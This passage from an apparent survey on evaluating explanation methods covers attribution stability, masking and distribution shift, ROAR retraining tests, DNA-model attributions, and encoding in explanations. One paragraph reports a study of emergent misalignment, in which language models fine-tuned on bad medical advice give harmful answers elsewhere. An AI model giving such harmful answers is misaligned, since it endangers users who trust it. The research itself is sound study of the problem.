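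If explanations differ between retrained networks, the explanation method is not necessarily at fault. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input should arguably have the same explanation, but retrained networks only choose the same class for most test texts, so one may rely on "superb" and another on "moving". Bogaert and colleagues accept this possibility, and *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) suggests that training may follow completely different paths from different seeds.

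Testing each network on the words highlighted for the other would help to separate real differences from noise. If removing "superb" affects the first network more and removing "moving" affects the second more, the explanations differ because the networks do. Masking words makes the reviews unnatural, but both networks receive the same altered reviews, so this is less likely to account for the whole difference.

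The choice of model can also make explanations stable. Bogaert and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives. Its explanations were identical every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

Importance scores tend to be more stable for longer units of text. *More Than Words* (2021) compared SHAP scores for sentences and tokens across two seeds, and the sentence scores were more stable in eight of 12 comparisons. For BERT on film reviews, the models from the two seeds had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of cases. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because a review has far fewer sentences than tokens. In a review of four sentences, two random rankings would agree on the top one a quarter of the time.

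### Averaging over an ensemble

When explanations vary between seeds, researchers can train several networks and average their scores. If every pair of explanations has a correlation of r, then the averages from two separate groups of K networks have a correlation of

$$r_K = \frac{K r}{1+(K-1)r}$$

If r is 0.15, as it is for the first French text, averages over 10 networks would have a correlation of 0.64. Averages over 50 networks, the number used in the gradient correction study, would have a correlation of 0.90.

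An explanation averaged over several networks may not describe any of them. If half the networks rely on "superb" and half on "moving", the average marks both words as equally important, although no network uses both. The average may be enough for a biologist who wants to know which features can predict binding, but it won't explain why one deployed classifier rejected a loan application. Averaging also preserves any bias that the explanations share, such as a preference for the first tokens. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* instead averages the weights during training, which leaves a single network to explain.

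### Patterns that recur across DNA sequences

A DNA model can predict well on new sequences and still have noisy attributions. Nagai and colleagues explain that training rewards accurate predictions, not smooth responses to small changes in the input, so the gradient can be unstable. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, 2022) proposed choosing networks by the consistency of their explanations as well as their accuracy. They reasoned that a motif should score highly in many sequences, while the strings that score highly because of noise should differ from one sequence to the next.

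Their simpler measure counts k-mers, which are strings of k letters, with k set to 6:

1. Compute attributions for each test sequence and mark the positions in the top 10% of that sequence's scores.
2. Extend each unbroken run of marked positions by two letters at one end, so as not to cut off part of a motif.
3. Count every six-letter string in the resulting segments and convert the counts to frequencies, p(w).
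4. Do the same for the complete test sequences to get the background frequencies, q(w).
5. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

If strings occur about as often in the high-scoring segments as in the background, D is near zero. If TGATAA makes up 10% of the strings in those segments but 0.1% of those in the background, it adds 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, to D.

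The other measure, called k-attr-mean, looks for recurring patterns in the scores themselves:

1. Apply the gradient correction, which makes the four scores at each position sum to zero.
2. Average the scores for each nucleotide over a window of three positions.
3. Because the four averages still sum to zero, convert them to three numbers without losing information. Each position is now a point in three-dimensional space.
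4. Keep the high-scoring positions and record the direction of each point from the origin as two angles, with a weight that depends on its distance.
5. Divide the angles into a fine grid, and compute the divergence between the resulting distribution and a blurred copy of it.

Tight clusters of points give a high value, because blurring changes them most. Points in the same cluster often shared a short sequence, such as part of a known motif.

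#### Whether consistency tracks the planted answer

Majdandzic and colleagues trained 390 networks on artificial sequences with planted motifs and kept the 327 with an AUC of at least 0.97. For each one, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average attribution at planted positions divided by the average of the ten highest attributions elsewhere. The table shows the average ratio for four types of network. They differ in whether noise was added to the inputs during training and in whether the first layer applies an exponential function to its output or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

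| Network | AUC | Signal-to-noise | k-mer measure | k-attr-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, standard training | 0.974 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Exponential, standard training | 0.976 | 1.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ReLU, noise added | 0.982 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Exponential, noise added | 0.980 | 2.49 | 1.13 | 0.78 |

Accuracy is almost the same in all four rows, but the signal-to-noise ratio varies threefold. The k-attr-mean measure ranks the better network higher in both pairs, while the k-mer measure gets the first pair wrong.

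Across the reported averages for all 26 types of network, the signal-to-noise ratio has a correlation of about 0.8 with k-attr-mean, 0.4 with the k-mer measure and 0.2 with AUC. The cutoff removed the less accurate networks, which limited how strongly AUC could correlate. The correlation for k-attr-mean is high mostly because the measure separates exponential networks from ReLU networks. Among the ReLU networks alone, its correlation drops to about 0.1, while that of the k-mer measure rises to about 0.8. Using both measures therefore seems safer than relying on either alone.

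Majdandzic and colleagues also applied the measures to 26 networks trained on real ATAC-seq data. The most accurate network's predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the measurements, and it scored 0.26 on k-attr-mean. Another network had a correlation of 0.60 but scored 0.53. The real data had no planted motifs, so they could only compare sequence logos by eye, and they judged that known motifs were clearer in the more consistent networks.

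Both measures can favour a network that has learned less. Suppose all six-letter strings are equally common in the background. If one network's high-scoring strings are all the same, D is ln 4,096, or 8.3. If another network's high-scoring strings are divided equally among five motifs, D is 6.7, although that network has learned more of the biology. A recurring pattern may also be an artefact of the experiment. The Tn5 enzyme has the same sequence preference throughout the genome, so a network that learned this preference could have very consistent attributions.

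#### The same motif in different sequences

SQUID (2024) explains a DNA model by fitting a simpler one to its predictions around a chosen sequence. In the benchmarks, it made 100,000 copies of the sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%, and ran the network on all of them. It then fitted the model

$$f(x) \approx g\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_l \theta_{l,x_l}\Big)$$

where θ_{l,x_l} is the contribution of the letter at position l and g is a curve that allows the output to level off. The fitted contributions serve as attribution scores.

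SQUID's developers compared it with other methods on 50 genomic sequences containing the same binding site. For each method, they computed the attributions around each site and measured how far each set of scores lay from the average of all 50. SQUID's scores varied less than those of established methods. This favours SQUID if the site does the same thing in every sequence. But if a network needs only one of two copies of a motif, a site should matter less when another copy is nearby, and a faithful explanation should reflect that difference. SQUID also describes the network's average behaviour over many altered sequences, which should smooth out some differences. Nagai and colleagues note that the computation required limits such methods to a few stretches of DNA.

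### Stable explanations that say nothing

A method that always highlights the first ten tokens is perfectly stable. It gives the same result for every seed, and averaging over an ensemble changes nothing. Randomizing the model's weights reveals that the method ignores them, but a slightly more elaborate method passes both the stability and randomization tests.

| What the method highlights | Changes when the weights are random | Stays the same with a new seed |
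|---|---|---|
| The first ten tokens | No | Yes |
| Ten tokens chosen at random | Yes | No |
| The first ten tokens if the model is accurate, otherwise ten at random | Yes | Yes |

None of these methods shows which tokens the model used. The k-mer measure would detect the last method's failure on most DNA, because the first ten letters of different sequences usually have little in common. It would miss this failure on messenger RNAs cut to begin at the start codon ATG, because they all begin with the same letters.

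The checks are therefore better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them. If a method's output stays the same after every weight is randomized, it can't be showing what the network learned, and an explanation that changes with the seed shouldn't be presented as a fact about the task. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence for an explanation, because none of them tests whether the model relied on the highlighted tokens. They also don't show which method to believe when several disagree about the same model, as *Position* found for DNA.

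## Does a drop after masking show importance, or only that the input looks strange?

Masking tests whether the trained model relied on the tokens an explanation marks as important, which the consistency checks can't do. But the model's output can also change because the masked input is unlike anything it was trained on. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a 99% probability that "The beautiful images and solemn words" comes from a favourable film review. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" with a token for unknown words lowers the probability to 72%. Replacing "The" as well raises it to 86%, and when "words" is the only word left, the probability is 95%, even though the input no longer contains any praise and training did not prepare the classifier for such an input.

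Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is tested on. If it can raise the model's output, it can presumably also lower it, so a drop after masking might have little to do with what the masked words contributed.

### Two versions of the objection

The best-known evidence comes from images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because the pictures looked unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues concluded that without retraining, one can't tell whether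 a drop comes from lost information or from distribution shift.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with this way of putting it. For one fixed model, they argue, there is no doubt about the cause of the drop: someone replaced the tokens, and this changed the prediction. A model that had seen masked inputs in training might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. Their own objection is about what people take the result to mean:

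1. Every importance score compares the real input with an altered one, so it depends on the model's response to the altered input.
2. People expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its training data about the tokens as evidence.
3. The training data contain no masked inputs. The model's response to them therefore depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights and the designer's choice of settings.
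4. The score then tells people something different from what they think it does.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure the importance of "superb", a researcher replaces it with the mask token, which is then the whole input. Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being favourable and the lone mask token 0.90. The importance of "superb" is the difference, 0.05. Another classifier, trained from a different seed, might also give "superb" 0.95 but give the mask token 0.20, for an importance of 0.75. Both classifiers have learned the same thing about "superb", and the importance differs only because they score the mask token differently.

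The argument is convincing about the size of a score, but less so about rankings. In the dictionary example, every word's importance is its own output minus the same number, so the order of the words doesn't depend on the mask token. For longer texts, a random baseline similarly corrects for the strangeness of masked input, but not for strangeness that depends on which words are hidden.

### Replacing words

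How strange the input looks depends partly on what replaces the hidden tokens. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding random tokens from BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They measured accuracy, assuming that a model stays more accurate when the altered inputs look more familiar.

| Replacement | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, but the model cannot attend to the hidden tokens | One of the two best |
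| Mask token | The special token used in pre-training | One of the two best |
| Deletion | A shorter text with the gaps closed | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of each hidden token's vector | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token for BERT on film reviews |
| Sampled words | Words suggested by a language model, with predictions averaged over several versions | Often more than 10 points below the best |

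The assumption is doubtful for sampled words. A language model filling the gap in "a ___ film" might write "dull" where the review had "superb". The result reads naturally, but the change in evidence alone would lower accuracy.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how improbable the altered text was according to the model under test. They called a text out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of the language model Gemma, they chose which tokens to alter by gradient size. 95% of texts were out-of-distribution when those tokens were replaced with mask tokens, 81% when they were hidden with the attention mask, and 20% when they were deleted. When a language model filled the gaps, between 1% and 8% of texts were out-of-distribution.

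The right replacement depends on the model. The mask token was among the best replacements in one study and among the worst in the other, probably because BERT and RoBERTa were pre-trained on text containing mask tokens, whereas Gemma was trained to predict the next token in ordinary text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also fine-tuned Gemma as a classifier, and almost none of the altered texts counted as out-of-distribution for that version, regardless of which replacement was used. They conclude that fine-tuned models are more resilient. But they cite evidence that fine-tuning damages the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise unusual text, so the out-of-distribution check may no longer work on the fine-tuned model.

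#### When the test and the explanation use the same replacement

What replaces a masked word can determine which explanation method scores best. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) re-examined input marginalization, which scores a word by replacing it with BERT's suggestions and averaging the change in the prediction. They compared it with deleting each word. The table gives the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

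| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Deleting each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. An earlier study reported that input marginalization was better, but it used only the BERT version of the test.

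Sampling replacement words can also hide a word's importance. In "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 98%, so sampling nearly always puts the original word back. The word's importance score is then near zero whether or not the classifier uses it. Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights three times, and the score stayed near zero each time. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation framework for language models, acknowledges that fluent replacements may also preserve some of the evidence and make a faithful explanation look worse than it is.

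### Replacing nucleotides

For DNA, the options have different strengths and weaknesses.

| Replacement | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown nucleotide (N) | Adds no new letters | Unfamiliar unless the training data contained many Ns |
| Random nucleotides | Looks like real DNA | Can create a new motif or change the overall composition |
| Complementary nucleotides (A for T, C for G and vice versa) | Keeps the proportion of G and C | Any new motif it creates appears every time |
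| Shuffled stretch | Keeps the composition | Cannot detect reliance on composition, and may leave part of a motif intact |
| Point mutation | Changes only one letter | Misses evidence that occurs twice, and can also create a new signal |

When Kurth and colleagues explained DNABERT-2, the type of replacement affected how DNABERT-2 compared with the convolutional network. In a model like DNABERT-2, whose tokens vary in length, changing a few letters can also move the token boundaries, so unchanged letters nearby may end up in different tokens.

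Masking with random letters can add evidence as well as remove it. A random stretch of 100 letters has about a 2% chance of containing any particular six-letter motif, and a model may respond to many motifs. The risk is far greater in DNA that codes for protein. The cell reads this DNA in groups of three letters, called codons, and three of the 64 possible codons (TAA, TAG and TGA) mark the end of the protein. If a researcher replaces ten codons with random letters, there is a 38% chance that at least one becomes a stop codon. The model's output may then drop sharply because of the new stop codon, even if the original letters had no effect on it.

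In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) found this effect even with single-letter changes. Their network predicts whether a cell will start making a protein at a given ATG in human DNA. They took 1,195 sequences that the network had correctly classified as start sites and tried every substitution at 200 positions in each, leaving the ATG unchanged. Of these 717,000 mutations, 18,682 reversed the prediction, and most of these created a stop codon.

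Suppose changing TGG to TGA, a stop codon, reverses a network's prediction. In silico mutagenesis will score the last G as important, although TGT or TGC might have left the prediction unchanged. The network relies on the absence of a stop codon, which is hard to show by highlighting letters.

Ozbulak and colleagues then applied seven attribution methods to the mutated sequences and checked whether the highest score fell on the changed codon. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best overall, but it found 97.9% of the new stop codons and only 3.3% of the other mutations after the start site. A likely reason is that a method can mark a new stop codon, whereas a mutation that destroys a useful feature may leave nothing to mark. Another is that a small change can alter the prediction for a sequence that was already close to the threshold, even if the strongest evidence against a start site lies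 elsewhere. Failing to highlight the changed codon is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful.

Single mutations at least produce ordinary-looking DNA. For longer replacements, researchers can reduce the risk of adding new signals by rejecting any that contain known motifs or stop codons. They should also check the spread of results across many random replacements, because an average can hide a few large drops caused by new motifs.

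### Removing tokens and training again

Hooker and colleagues' solution is to train new models on the altered inputs. Their test is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an explanation for every example in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the features ranked highest, such as the top 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training set.
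4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set. A larger fall counts in favour of the explanation method.

On three image datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, as a demonstration by Hooker and colleagues shows. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features as most important. Without retraining, removing these features quickly reduced accuracy, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, as ROAR does, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that ROAR evaluated the ranking correctly.

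But the same random noise ran through all 16 features. A model fitted by least squares, as this one was, will generally use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. Masking therefore correctly showed that the original model needed those 12 features. The retrained model learned to cancel the noise in another way, so ROAR correctly showed that the data contained enough information without them.

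Redundant evidence causes the same mismatch. If every positive DNA sequence contains two copies of a motif, and the original model uses only copy A, an explanation that marks copy A is faithful. After copy A is removed, the retrained model can learn to use copy B, so accuracy doesn't fall and the explanation looks worthless. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses this with Recursive ROAR, which removes some tokens, retrains, explains the new model and removes more tokens. It then removes copy B in a later round. This takes a lot of computation, because each round needs new explanations for the entire training set. The paper describes the test as infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models such as T5. Another limitation is that, after the first round, the test evaluates explanations of the retrained models rather than the original.

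#### What the retrained model can learn from the gaps

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained model can also learn to predict the label from the positions of the gaps left by removal. A variant called ROAD makes the gaps harder to detect by filling them with noisy values estimated from their surroundings.

Negative scores can also reveal the predicted class to the retrained model. Suppose an explanation method gives positive scores to words that support a review's predicted class and negative scores to words that count against it. ROAR removes the highest-scoring words first, so favourable reviews lose words like "superb" but keep the occasional "dull", while unfavourable reviews lose "dull" and keep "superb". The retrained model can then learn that "superb" indicates an unfavourable review. Its accuracy stays high, so the explanation method gets a poor score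 even though it correctly told the two kinds of word apart.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this the Sign issue and analyse it for images. They propose either removing features by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping only the highest-ranked features and retraining on those. They also retrain only the final layer, using 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of epochs. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original network unchanged.

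Cai and colleagues compared explanation methods on three small image datasets. Under ROAR, with 90% of the features removed, every method did worse than random. When they kept the top features instead, integrated gradients consistently did best. They count this in favour of their new tests because integrated gradients has the strongest theoretical basis of the methods. That reasoning is partly circular, since it judges the tests by whether they favour the expected winner. On a larger image transformer, integrated gradients was almost indistinguishable from random even under the new tests.

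A higher ROAR score also doesn't necessarily mean a more informative explanation. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished attributions without using the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score, and the improvement went along with blurrier masks. None of these studies tested whether the same holds for sequences. If it does, smoothing the scores of neighbouring nucleotides might raise a method's rank.

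### Teaching the model what a mask means

Another remedy is to include masked inputs in the original training. Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of each example to the training data, with the same label and a random 5% to 50% of its tokens left visible. The model learns to predict the label from the tokens that remain visible. This training reduced accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On inputs with random tokens hidden, it improved accuracy by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of replacing the hidden tokens.

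On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52.0 points for ordinary models to 36.3 for models trained with masked copies. Hase and colleagues take such differences as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the scores. They may be right, but the training itself could also explain the drop. Learning to predict from a few random tokens encourages a model to use many different clues, so removing any of them does less harm.

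Distribution shift seems to affect the size of the scores more than the ranking of methods, at least while most of the text remains visible. Hase and colleagues report results for eight explanation methods on five datasets. On each dataset, the five methods with the best comprehensiveness are the same for both kinds of model, although their order sometimes changes. Rankings by sufficiency, which is measured on inputs with most of the tokens hidden, are less stable. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, LIME moves from seventh place to fourth.

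#### Faithfulness measurable models

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) develop the idea into a "faithfulness measurable model", one trained so that explanations of it can be tested by masking. While fine-tuning RoBERTa, they leave half of each batch of examples intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. This did not reduce average performance on unmasked inputs across 16 datasets, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

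They also check whether masked inputs have become familiar to the model. With every token hidden, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary fine-tuned models did worse, while models trained with masks matched that baseline. A statistical test then compared the network's internal activations on masked test inputs with those on masked validation data, and only the models trained with masks consistently passed. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, because the test can only detect unfamiliar ones.

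One test of an explanation masks the top-ranked tokens in steps, recomputing the ranking each time as in Recursive ROAR but without retraining the model. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On film reviews, the score was 12.2 for the gradient, 31.8 for integrated gradients and 51.6 for hiding one token at a time. Multiplying the gradient by the input scored −3.7, worse than random. Hiding one token at a time scored high partly because the explanation and the test use the same replacement, as in the comparison by Pham and colleagues. Methods that distinguish positive from negative evidence also have an advantage, because masking the tokens they rank highest can push the model towards the opposite class.

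This approach suits DNA models such as DNABERT-2, which already learn from masked sequences. It doesn't help with a model that someone else has trained and deployed, unless its developers fine-tune it again and deploy the new version.

#### A language model trained with masks

Researchers have now applied the idea to a large language model, Steerling-8B, which was trained to reconstruct text with anywhere from none to all of its tokens hidden. The company Guide Labs describes the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which counts an attribution as faithful if its scores predict what happens when the input changes (agreement) and training has prepared the model for that change (validity). Masking the input of an ordinary language model usually fails the validity condition.

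Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The model includes other features meant to make it interpretable, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of masking support alone.

A model trained to reconstruct hidden words is familiar with masks, but it learns to treat a mask as a word to be guessed rather than as the absence of a word. If it can infer "stepping" from "a good ___ stone", hiding the word may change the model's output very little. The score then measures what a word adds to its context, which is a reasonable definition of importance, but not the only one.

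### Writing a natural alternative

Next-token models like Gemma have no mask token from pre-training, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose replacing important words with fluent text instead of masking them. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps so that the text fits a chosen label. For each input, the editor rewrites the 10% of tokens that the explanation method ranks highest, aiming for the label that the tested model considered second most likely. If the prediction doesn't change, they allow 20%, and so on up to 50%. An explanation method does well if the editor can change the prediction by rewriting few tokens.

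For the fine-tuned Gemma on film reviews, with one of three editors, an average of 33.5% of tokens had to be rewritten when they were chosen by gradient size, compared with 44.6% when chosen at random and 45.7% when chosen by integrated gradients. For the instruction-tuned version on news articles, no method consistently beat random choice.

The inputs look more natural, but the editor adds evidence as well as removing it. If an explanation marks the unimportant word "film" in "a charming film", the editor can write "a charming failure" and reverse the prediction. An explanation may therefore score well for marking places where a strong new word fits, whether or not the original word mattered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge the related risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model. Having the editor fill the same gaps without aiming for a particular label would help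 separate the effect of removing evidence from the effect of adding it.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Retraining is a more natural test when the question is about training itself. Fine-tuning a language model on bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) ask which tokens in the training responses are responsible. They score each token by how much an earlier round of fine-tuning raised its probability, then fine-tune new models on the same text with 40% of the response tokens left out of the loss. The new models still read those tokens but are not trained to produce them. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to eight non-medical questions.

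| Tokens left out of the loss | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Since the text stays intact, strange inputs can't explain the result, and the random control rules out the number of omitted tokens as the cause. But the top-scoring tokens tended to be harder to predict, so omitting them removed more of the training signal than omitting random ones, which could also explain the result. Masud and Parvez acknowledge this, and a control matched on loss would address it. They also trained only one model per condition. The test shows which tokens affect the outcome of training, but not which words in a prompt led a finished model to a particular answer.

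### Why scores cannot be compared across models

Two models that are equally good at a task can respond very differently to masked inputs. Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of toxic Wikipedia comments, which scored 90.3 and 90.7 on a standard measure of accuracy. For each comment, they hid tokens in order of their integrated gradients until the prediction changed. They then scored each model by the average share of tokens still visible at that point, counting a comment as zero if its prediction never changed. BERT scored 30.4% and RoBERTa 11.8%, which might suggest that BERT's explanations are much more faithful.

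RoBERTa's prediction never changed for 86% of the comments as tokens were hidden, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are inoffensive, and hiding words in an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic. It seems that BERT tends to call a heavily masked comment toxic and RoBERTa doesn't. Among only the comments whose prediction changed, the comparison reverses, because BERT needed about 67% of the tokens hidden on average and RoBERTa only about 16%. Neither comparison shows which model has the better explanations.

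Crothers and colleagues therefore recommend using masking to compare explanation methods on one model, not to compare different models. Subtracting each model's random baseline helps, but one model may still react more strongly than the other to the loss of particular tokens.

### Which model each test is about

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that the remedies test different models.

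| Test | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Masking with no further training | The original model, on inputs that may be unfamiliar |
| ROAR | New models trained on altered data |
| Recursive ROAR | A series of new models, each explained in turn |
| Retraining the final layer | Most of the original network, with a new final layer |
| Training with masked copies | A model that expects masks, which may or may not be the deployed one |
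| Generated counterfactuals | The original model, together with the editor's choice of words |
| TAME | The effect of training tokens on new models |

"Important" can mean that this model needs the token or that the data contain no substitute for it, and no experiment can show which meaning we should use. ROAR addresses only the second, so it can't explain a deployed classifier's decision, but it can help show which motifs are indispensable for predicting binding.

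Researchers can use planted signals to measure how much of a drop comes from the strangeness of the input. They could train a classifier on reviews whose labels depend only on an inserted token, then confirm that it ignores the other words by swapping them for ordinary ones. Next, they could hide half of the other words but keep the inserted token. Any change in the output would be due to the strangeness of the input, because the hidden words had no bearing on the label. Comparing this change with the effect of removing the inserted token would show how much strangeness distorts the results for each method of hiding words. Repeating the experiment with several seeds, with and without masked training, would also test Hase and colleagues' claim that the response to unfamiliar inputs depends on random variation in training.

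## Can an explanation score well by giving away the answer?

Accurate predictions from the tokens an explanation shows can be misleading. The method that chose the tokens has usually read the whole input, so its choice can reveal the answer even when the tokens themselves are irrelevant. This problem is called encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a medical example. A method explains a diagnosis by showing one item from the patient's record: height when pneumonia is likely, and hair colour when a common cold is likely. Neither item is relevant to the illness, but a reader who notices the pattern can predict the diagnosis as well as from the full record.

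Such a code can emerge in training without anyone designing it. Many methods train a selector network together with a predictor network that receives only the selected tokens. The two networks are rewarded for accurate predictions, and *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that they can achieve this accuracy by developing a code. Puli and colleagues describe one of its results on handwritten digits, in which a single black background pixel predicted the digit with more than 90% accuracy. Black pixels all look alike, so the information must have been in the pixel's position.

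### A definition of encoding

Encoding can also involve words that look relevant. In an example from Puli and colleagues, every film review has one of two forms. The first is "My day was terrible, but the movie was ___", where the blank is "good" or "not great". The second is "The movie was ___, but the day was not great", where the blank is "not great" or "terrible". The fourth word can be "terrible" in both forms, but it describes the day in the first and the movie in the second.

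Suppose an explanation shows this "terrible" whenever the review is unfavourable, and otherwise shows the phrase that describes the film. If both forms and both fillings are equally common, two thirds of reviews whose fourth word is "terrible" are unfavourable. But when the explanation shows that word, the review is always unfavourable, because whether the word is shown depends on other words that the reader can't see.

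To define this precisely, let v be the set of positions that the explanation shows, x_v the tokens in those positions and y the label. Let E_v be 1 if the method chooses exactly those positions for an input, and 0 if it chooses others. The explanation is encoding if, for some choices v and token values a that together occur with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

The symbol ⊥̸ means "is not independent of". Suppose we group all the inputs that have the same tokens in the same positions by whether the method shows those positions. If the labels are distributed differently in the two groups, the selection carries information that the tokens don't.

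An explanation can give away the answer only if the shown tokens don't fully determine which tokens were chosen, and the choice itself helps to predict the label. Methods that always show the first ten tokens or choose tokens by coin toss are therefore not encoding. They may be useless, but they don't mislead anyone about how well the shown tokens predict the label.

The definition applies to explanations of both data and models. For explanations of models, Puli and colleagues recommend taking y from the model's predictions rather than the true labels.

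### Three bits

Their simplest example has three bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of a otherwise. If c is 0, the label copies b in the same way. So c determines which of the other bits matters but doesn't predict the label by itself.

An explanation that shows a when c is 1, and b when c is 0, always shows the bit that the label probably copied. Predicting that the label equals the shown bit is right 90% of the time, which is as good as predicting from all three bits. But the value of a alone predicts the label only 70% of the time, because the label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1 and 50% of the time when c is 0, and each case occurs half the time. The extra 20 percentage points come from c, which the explanation used to choose the bit but did not show.

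#### Why ROAR and FRESH miss it

ROAR, which removes the marked features and retrains the model, gives this explanation the best possible score. Removing a when c is 1, or b when c is 0, leaves only c and a feature that is irrelevant for that input. The position of the gap reveals c, but c doesn't predict the label. The retrained model can therefore only guess, which under ROAR means that the explanation found everything important.

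The form of FRESH that Puli and colleagues analyse deletes the shown bit instead of masking it, and the result is the same. Training a new model on the shown bit alone wouldn't expose the problem either, because that bit matches the label 90% of the time.

#### What EVAL-X detects

EVAL-X, from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trains a separate evaluator on inputs with randomly chosen features hidden. A random choice carries no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn a code. It learns only how well the visible values predict the label. The score is the average log probability that it gives to the correct label:

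$$\text{EVAL-X}(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

Here e is the explanation method, and higher scores are better. The table gives the scores for four explanations of the three-bit example. The calculations use natural logarithms and assume a perfect evaluator. The last column is explained below.

| What the explanation shows | Probability justified by the shown values | How often the prediction is right | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
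|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it selects | 0.9 | 90% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the bit that c selects | 0.7 | 90% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | 0.7 | 70% | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | 0.5 | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The second row shows the encoding explanation, and it is the only row where the justified probability and the success rate differ. EVAL-X correctly ranks this explanation below the one that also shows c. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can achieve the highest possible EVAL-X score. To achieve it, the shown values would have to predict the label as well as the full input does, and then the choice of which values to show could add no further information about the label.

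This depends on scoring probabilities. An evaluator that guesses the more likely label is right 90% of the time in both of the first two rows, so its accuracy would not reveal the encoding.

EVAL-X also ranks the encoding explanation above both explanations that always show the same bit. If an explanation may show only one bit, the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. Limits like this are common because short explanations are easier to read.

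The same problem affects REAL-X, a method from *Have We Learned to Explain?* that trains its selector against a predictor that has learned from randomly masked inputs. Puli and colleagues tested it on images in which a colour determines whether the upper or lower animal picture sets the label. Limited to one of four patches, REAL-X could not show both the colour and the relevant animal, and it showed the animal in every image. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tested REAL-X on other data and let it choose how many features to show. There it always included the switch, the feature that, like the colour, determines which other features matter. The limit on length therefore seems to be largely responsible for the encoding.

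#### A penalty for encoding

STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

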